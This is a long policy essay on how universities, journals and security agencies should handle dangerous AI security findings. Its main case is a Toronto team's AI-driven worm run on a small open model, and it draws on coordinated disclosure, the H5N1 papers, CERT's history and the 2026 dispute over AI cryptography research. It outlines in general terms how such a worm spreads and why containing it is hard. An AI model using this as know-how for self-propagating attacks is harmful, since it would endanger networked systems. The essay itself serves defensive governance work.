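The model's name is the hardest omission to defend. The paper gives the model's year of publication and the memory of the GPU it fits on (80 gigabytes), which leaves a fairly short list of candidates. An attacker starting now would probably choose a newer model anyway. Other researchers could use the name to test whether this model was unusually good at hacking or whether many others would have done as well. Withholding the name in June may have given defenders a little more time, but the team could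 reasonably release it once better small models are common.

Many redactions could be temporary. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders* (2026), a study of AI-written exploits, withholds exploit solutions for particular flaws while disclosure to the software's makers is pending. The study acknowledges that this limits other researchers' ability to rerun the tests, but secrecy should no longer be needed once the makers have released patches and users have installed them. No single patch would make the Toronto code safe to publish, so there is no clear point at which it could be released.

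That makes vetted access more important, though each laboratory given a copy of the worm is another place it could be stolen from. If 50 laboratories each had a 1% chance per year of losing their copy to a thief, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With five laboratories, it would be about 5%.

A safer arrangement would let approved researchers run their tests on Toronto's isolated network and take away only the results. The team would have to provide staff and computing time for visitors, but could avoid relying on the security of dozens of other laboratories. Researchers who need only records of network traffic could receive those without access to the worm.

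### Why coordinated disclosure fits badly

Security researchers already have a settled practice called coordinated disclosure for ordinary software flaws. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who confirms it and writes a patch. The two sides then publish the details at about the same time.

A publication deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready. Google's Project Zero team gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a patch within that time, the team usually publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

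Telling a company privately before publishing works because the company can fix the problem, and publishing does much less harm after the fix. Neither is true of the Toronto worm, because no single company could block all the ways it spreads. That would take the owners of millions of machines, and nobody can tell all of them privately.

Coordinated disclosure can work with several companies when each has something specific to fix, as in Kaminsky's case, but it gets harder as the group grows. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chip makers about the processor flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. The chip makers privately told other companies, but Intel did not tell the US government's cyber response team before the news leaked in January 2018.

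Researchers should still follow the ordinary disclosure procedure when an AI agent discovers a new flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that they owe the software's maker the same warning whether a person or a language model found it.

Two features of the practice would also help when researchers disclose a worm. One is a private warning to the organisations that can act on it. Security companies could write detection rules, for example, and cloud companies could prepare to isolate hijacked GPU machines. The other is a fixed publication date, which gives everyone a reason to finish preparing on time.

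### The H5N1 influenza papers

The conference team compared its worm to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a germ more dangerous so they can study it. The best-known dispute about publishing such work began in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections.

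Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review both. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government was to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could not enforce its advice, but the journals held the papers back.

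On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Several things had changed:

- The revised papers made clear that the viruses were less deadly than many people had feared. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die of it.
- The board had heard new evidence that knowing the exact mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds.
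- Nobody had found a workable way to share the details with only the right people. Export controls and freedom-of-information law were among the obstacles.

Both papers were out in full by the end of June.

The most useful lesson for AI research comes from the failure to find a way to share the details. The board's original compromise depended on a private channel that did not exist, so the remaining options were to publish everything or leave health officials without the information. The Toronto team has made a similar compromise, and its private channel does not appear to be open yet either. A university should set up vetted access before it approves a redacted paper, or at least commit to a date for doing so.

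The case for withholding a worm's code is stronger than it was for withholding the flu papers. Someone who read Fouchier's methods would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus, while anyone with a suitable computer can copy and run a program. Defenders also need the code less, because they can patch and segment their networks without seeing it.

The board saw the flu papers only after the scientists had done the experiments and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. In March 2012 the US government began requiring its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins, to spot such problems earlier. Universities could likewise review projects on AI-driven worms before anyone builds a worm, when they can still ask whether a less dangerous experiment would answer the question.

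### Should one university decide?

As far as the public account shows, the Toronto team and its university made the final decision about publication themselves, and both stood to gain from wide coverage. They may well have judged the risks fairly, but another university might not judge them fairly in the same position.

Leaving the choice to each team also favours publication, even when most teams would be cautious. Suppose five teams make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Under a shared rule, the cautious teams could restrain a team that misjudged the risk.

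Guan and colleagues want independent review of containment and shared standards for which details to withhold, weighing the need to repeat an experiment against the risk of misuse. They also want vetted researchers to have access to sensitive code and data under agreed conditions. They suggest borrowing from biosecurity reviews and coordinated disclosure. These are good proposals, but Guan and colleagues don't say who would write or enforce the standards.

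*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* proposes that journals and conferences require authors to assess whether attackers or defenders gain more from the work, what safeguards they used, whether they could take back what they release, and how easily someone could put it to use. The paper also recommends access controls for the parts of a system that carry out attacks.

Journals would often act too late to enforce a rule, though. Computer scientists usually post their papers online before a journal has reviewed them, as the Toronto team did. Universities and funders are better placed, because they can refuse approval or money before the work starts. But they have no control over a company or an independent group that pays for its own research.

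In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), more than 400 scientists propose an international body to set standards for containing AI models that are good at hacking. Organisations would have to report containment failures to it, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter is about containment rather than publication, but a body with that expertise could also advise universities on which findings to withhold.

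Under publication rules, a cautious committee could withhold a finding that defenders need, and nobody outside would know what they had missed. If a rule had blocked the Toronto paper entirely, governments might still assume that small models are too weak to drive a worm. A committee should therefore have to explain each restriction in writing and set a date to review it.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

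A national cybersecurity agency is the obvious first contact in government, because it can judge the threat and warn others. But in Britain and Canada that agency is part of an intelligence service, which may want to keep a useful method secret, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Researchers should propose a publication date when they first make contact, so that a slow reply does not block publication.

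A reasonable order for a finding like Toronto's would be:

1. Before building anything, the team asks the university and an outside containment expert to review the plan.
2. Once the result is solid, it tells the national cybersecurity agency and proposes to publish in about 60 days.
3. About a month before publication, it gives a short private warning to agencies in allied countries, major security and cloud companies, and the developer of the model. None of them needs the code.
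4. It publishes the results, says which bodies it consulted, and opens vetted access on the same day.

The 60-day wait is a compromise. A longer wait would give security companies more time to prepare, but each person told about the finding makes a leak more likely. If attackers are already using the method, the team should shorten the wait to days and publish the signs of infection first.

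## How do security agencies and universities work together?

Security agencies and universities work together mostly through research grants, training programmes and voluntary reporting of software flaws. These arrangements have worked best when agencies offered researchers something they wanted and left them free to publish. None of the public arrangements in Britain, Canada or the United States seems designed for a finding like the Toronto worm, so Guan and colleagues had to work out their own arrangement with the Canadian authorities.

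### The Morris worm and the first response centre

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself to about 6,000 computers. He apparently meant it as a harmless experiment. It spread by exploiting software flaws, guessing passwords and using links between computers that were set up to accept each other's users without a password. It kept the machines so busy that they could do little else.

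Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and other institutions analyzed the worm and had largely removed it within 48 hours, but they had trouble contacting one another. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, because the worm had clogged the network. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs and had no specialist on site to judge it.

The NSA's National Computer Security Center held a meeting on the Morris worm on 8 November 1988. Its *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) credit an "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, with beating the worm, and warn that the government would need these scientists' trust. The participants wanted a round-the-clock centre supported by the NSA and NIST, the US standards agency.

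DARPA was the first to set up a response team. On 14 November, its deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start a team there (Claims Journal, 2015). The Defense Department announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December. It began with only "a handshake agreement" and got its first call that night, according to *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of such teams (Slayton and Clarke, 2020). By the end of the week, its manager had found four people to work on it part-time.

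DARPA already sponsored the SEI at Carnegie Mellon, so it did not have to create a new institution. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) also pointed to the institute's close ties to the military, industry and researchers. William Scherlis, one of the DARPA officials who proposed the team, wanted a place where organisations could safely share information they might not want to make public, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. A university whose computers had just been compromised would probably have found it easier to call Carnegie Mellon than the NSA.

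CERT staff answered calls, passed technical problems to experts, warned users and helped software makers repair flaws, but they could not order anyone to act. The Department of Defense regarded CERT as a prototype for a national centre under the NSA and NIST, according to its *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). CERT filled much of that role itself until 2003, when the Department of Homeland Security used it as a model for a government team.

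One centre was not enough. In 1989 a worm called WANK spread on a different network, and scientists at several sites analysed it separately. Small errors in their analyses kept them from realising they were all studying the same worm. The next year, CERT and ten other teams formed an information-sharing group, now called FIRST. By 1996 it had 59 members, 42 of them American, and it later grew to more than 300 teams in 68 countries. Scherlis considered this better than one large team, which nobody would have trusted enough.

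CERT also frustrated some researchers because, in its early years, it usually kept a flaw secret until the maker had a patch, and some makers took a very long time. Frustrated researchers began publishing flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq in 1993, and CERT adopted its 45-day deadline in 2000.

A later case did more damage to trust. In 2014, SEI researchers funded by the Defense Department studied how to identify people using Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The FBI obtained some of the results by subpoena and used them to find a suspect, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016. SEI also asked people to report security problems in confidence. Even if a university promises not to volunteer its data to the police, a court can order it to hand the data over.

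### The NSA and academic cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and checking who sent them. Governments did most of the advanced work until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use such research to protect their own messages.

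In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE that its cryptography conferences might break arms-export law. He wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later found that the agency had not told him to write the letter. Stanford's lawyers still took the threat seriously. At a conference that October, Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because the university thought it could defend a professor more easily than a student.

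The government then imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Under the order, he could have gone to prison for describing his invention. Officials withdrew the order within about two months, after public protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a less hostile arrangement. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included the NSA's top lawyer. In February 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial of pre-publication review:

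1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA.
2. The agency replies promptly. If it objects to a passage, it explains why as far as secrecy allows.
3. An author who disagrees can ask a five-member committee for advice. The NSA's director chooses two members, and the president's science adviser chooses three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The author and publisher make the final decision.

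Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that any restraint was necessary.

Many authors took part, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. Some sent their papers to the agency and to colleagues at the same time, which gave the agency early notice but no real chance to stop a paper. The scheme calmed the dispute, but there is little public evidence that it prevented any harm.

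Security agencies have sometimes helped researchers. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on an invention by three Israeli scientists, who had already lectured about it in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days, and Adi Shamir, one of the three, credited the NSA with quietly helping to get it withdrawn.

The review gradually stopped without formally ending. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, who was then at Xerox. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online, making the agency's objection pointless. During the 1990s banks and software companies came to depend on public cryptography, so the NSA had to deal with them as well as a few dozen professors. The United States relaxed most of its export limits on encryption in 2000.

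The agency's British counterpart, GCHQ, had already shown that secrecy can do little to prevent independent discovery. Its mathematicians found the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but American academics had published the same ideas by 1977.

### The choice between classified and unrestricted research

In 1982, the Defense Department's objections led scientists to withdraw about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego, many of them at the last minute. President Reagan issued the main US policy on the subject, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), on 21 September 1985, partly in response to such conflicts.

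The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Before awarding a grant, the funding agency must consider whether the work needs classification. If the agency does not classify it, the government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, unless a statute allows this. An agency therefore usually cannot leave work unclassified and still ask for control over its publication.

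This policy gives students and universities certainty. For example, a foreign doctoral student can join an unclassified project without worrying that an official will restrict the thesis three years later. Later administrations, including those of George W. Bush and Barack Obama, reaffirmed the policy.

It fits offensive AI research less well, because a team may not know at the start how dangerous its results will be. Suppose a university gets a grant to test whether small models can find weak passwords, and its agent unexpectedly learns to spread through the whole test network. Classifying the project then would exclude most of the team, and the university might have nowhere to store its own data legally.

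Under NSDD-189, researchers can still withhold details voluntarily, as the Toronto team did. The directive restrains US agencies that fund research, so it would not have applied to a Canadian project without American money. It also does not cover AI companies' private research, where the dispute of late 2026 arose.

### The cryptography dispute of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world was already replacing its older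 algorithms.

Other findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could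 steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these were not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause.

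On 2 December the NSA called on defenders to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of new methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect these methods. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

But nobody said which current standards were affected or how badly. Without that information, speculation grew increasingly dire, as Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. Anthropic had published unrelated work on post-quantum methods two days before the NSA's warning, which added to the confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged and a US official said that "people don't need to hoard food".

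Naming the affected standards might have calmed people who did not use them, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. If the companies and the government had released the 5 December statement three days earlier, with the NSA's warning, they could have avoided some of the panic without helping attackers.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them.

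Good evidence supports Goldwasser's second argument. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months of each other, much as GCHQ and the American academics had done in the 1970s. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her want to continue their research, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

Supporters of a pause could reply that rediscovery takes time, which defenders need, and that a finding nobody has made can't be stolen. If the best Chinese laboratories are a year behind, an American pause might give banks most of another year to change their systems. But the banks probably would not use that year without a warning, and the government could only give a convincing warning because someone had done the research.

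The better compromise seems to be to continue the research under tight security but delay publishing the methods, which is roughly what the companies described on 5 December. Limiting the work to a small team might also improve security, but giving the NSA control over that team would be a mistake, because the agency also breaks foreign codes and has reasons to leave some weaknesses unfixed.

The 1981 scheme was fairer in that its rules were public, authors could appeal, and everyone knew they could refuse. The public has seen no comparable rules for the 2026 request. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

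### What this means for research on AI-driven worms

Independent discovery is at least as likely for worms as for cryptography. The Toronto team used one modest model that anyone could download, while the cryptographic findings came from unreleased models at two of the world's richest AI companies. Asking one university to stop would therefore gain little time. Early notice would still let an agency check whether criminals were already trying something similar.

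The argument for publishing everything is weaker for worms than for cryptography. Other mathematicians need to see an attack on a cipher to check it, and the description is often the whole result. A team that builds a worm can withhold the software and still publish useful results, as the Toronto team did. A thief could also use the worm immediately, whereas exploiting a mathematical weakness may require enormous computing power.

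Over several years, a few standards bodies and software companies can replace a weak cipher in much of the world's software, but nobody can fix reused passwords and badly configured servers that way. Replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can read once the cipher is broken, whereas segmenting a network protects it against worms released later. Secrecy before the repair is therefore more valuable in cryptography, and an early public warning is more valuable for worms.

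### The partnerships that exist today

Britain comes closest to having a standing partnership on AI security. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings together GCHQ, the NCSC and other government bodies with the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and companies. Its researchers study attacks on AI systems and the use of AI in attacks. The AI Security Institute works more openly. It is part of a civilian ministry, funds outside researchers and publishes many of its tests, but it can draw on the NCSC's knowledge.

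The NSA's largest university programme mainly supports training. Since 1999 it has recognised colleges as National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity, and more than 400 now hold that status. Recognition brings little money by itself, but makes a college eligible for certain grants and its students for scholarships. From 2012 the agency also paid for small university research centres called "lablets", which published openly on basic problems in security.

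Canada's best-known rules restrict who may take part in research. Since May 2024 the main federal research funders have refused grants for work that advances a sensitive technology if anyone on the project is currently affiliated with or funded by an institution on a government list. The list names about 100 institutions, mostly in China, Iran and Russia, and the sensitive technologies include AI and cybersecurity. The rule applies regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen with no such link can take part. Under a more cooperative programme, CSE and the research council NSERC fund unclassified university work on subjects such as secure AI.

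| | Who sets the questions | Who may take part | Who may publish | What researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK's LASR | Government and its partners | Partner institutions; some posts need clearance | Researchers for open work, with limits on sensitive work | Funding and contact with GCHQ experts |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, with proposals from outside | Grants are open to many outside researchers; staff need vetting | Grant holders usually publish; the institute withholds risky details | Funding, advice and sometimes computing power |
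| NSA university programmes | The NSA sets standards and broad topics | Recognised US colleges; scholarships are for US citizens | Researchers, for unclassified work | Recognition, scholarships and some grants |
| Canadian federal grants | Mostly researchers; CSE helps choose topics in its joint programme | Anyone without a listed affiliation, for sensitive subjects | Researchers; the rules add no pre-publication review | Funding and advice on research security |

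Public records contain much more about what these programmes spend and whom they train than about what they have achieved against attacks. The AI Security Institute is the partial exception because its published tests have shown governments how quickly AI models are improving at hacking.

The Canadian rules apply to the people on a project before it starts, not to its findings. They would not have made the Toronto worm less dangerous, and overly broad rules could have kept people who knew how to contain it off the project.

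### Export controls on intrusion software

Export law can affect researchers who share hacking tools with colleagues abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada, to control exports of arms and sensitive technology. In December 2013 its members added to the list of controlled exports tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

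The controls cover those tools and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. This exemption was supposed to protect researchers, who often have to send a software maker an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. But explaining how the exploit works could still count as exporting technology. When the United States proposed strict rules in 2015, Google said it might need thousands of licences for ordinary security work. The government withdrew the proposal and negotiated changes.

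In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared for two purposes:

- Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix.
- Cyber incident response covers sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

The US version took effect in March 2022, with a further licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports. The exception is limited for some governments and countries.

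These exemptions suit a researcher in Toronto who tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but they fit an AI-driven worm less well. No single maker can fix the worm, and a university in another country that wants to study it is not necessarily responsible for fixing anything. In addition, the exemptions apply to technology, and a worm's working code may instead count as a controlled tool for delivering intrusion software.

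Export controls generally don't cover publicly available information, so a team might need a permit to send its worm to one vetted laboratory abroad but not to publish the same code. This wrongly encourages teams to publish the code instead of sharing it privately. Governments could correct this with a general licence that lets named institutions share code for approved defensive research, provided the recipients keep it isolated.

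### How to design a standing channel

A standing channel would give universities a known contact for dangerous AI findings. Researchers can already report ordinary security flaws, but a worm would need a separate channel. For ordinary flaws, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* directs researchers to VINCE, a reporting platform that CISA sponsors and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute hosts, so the university still does some of CERT's original job. CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands have also issued joint guidance on working with outside security researchers, according to ExecutiveGov.

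An intelligence agency acting as host can compare findings with secret reports about criminals and foreign states, and it already has secure buildings. But researchers may fear that it will use their work for its own attacks. A university or civilian agency would probably hear from more people, though it would know less and might be easier to hack. CERT's history supports choosing a civilian host with a few intelligence staff attached.

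Wherever the reporting channel is based, its rules should forbid the government from using a reported finding offensively. Intelligence agencies would lose some opportunities, but without the rule, each offensive use would make other researchers less likely to report. There is some precedent in the US process for deciding whether the government may keep a zero-day secret, which already makes an exception for flaws that outside researchers intend to disclose. China, by contrast, has since 2021 required makers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours and limited what researchers can tell foreigners. This gives officials early knowledge of many flaws, but other countries have good reason to suspect that some reach Chinese hackers.

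Reporting to security agencies could be voluntary or a condition of public funding. Compulsory reporting would catch more of the careless teams that a voluntary system misses, but it could push work towards private companies and countries without such a rule. A reasonable compromise would require publicly funded teams to report plans to build self-copying AI attacks, but leave publication decisions to the university. The requirement should be narrow, because an agency that receives every paper on network security will soon stop reading them carefully.

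The channel also needs a deadline. If officials have not objected within 30 days, the team should be free to continue, and any objection should come with a reason and a right to appeal, as in 1981. Thirty days is short for reviewing a complicated finding, so officials may sometimes miss a real danger. But an open-ended review would be worse, because a doctoral student could lose a year and other universities would stop contacting officials.

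Clearances create a harder conflict. An agency can share secret information about attacks with cleared researchers, which might greatly improve their defences. But Guan and colleagues worked at institutions in both Canada and Britain, and many computer science students in North America are foreign citizens. A channel open only to cleared nationals would exclude many of the people most likely to make such a discovery. Agencies would do better to accept reports from anyone and clear a small group of academics to advise on them, though these advisers could not always explain their advice to colleagues.

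Finally, agencies should give researchers something in return for sharing their findings. CERT attracted calls because it helped the callers. An agency could offer an expert review of a team's containment, records of real attacks with the exploits removed, or time on a secure test network. It should also publish how many findings it received each year, how often it asked for changes and how long it took to answer. The NSA published too little of this information in the 1980s for outsiders to judge whether reviewing papers had made anyone safer.
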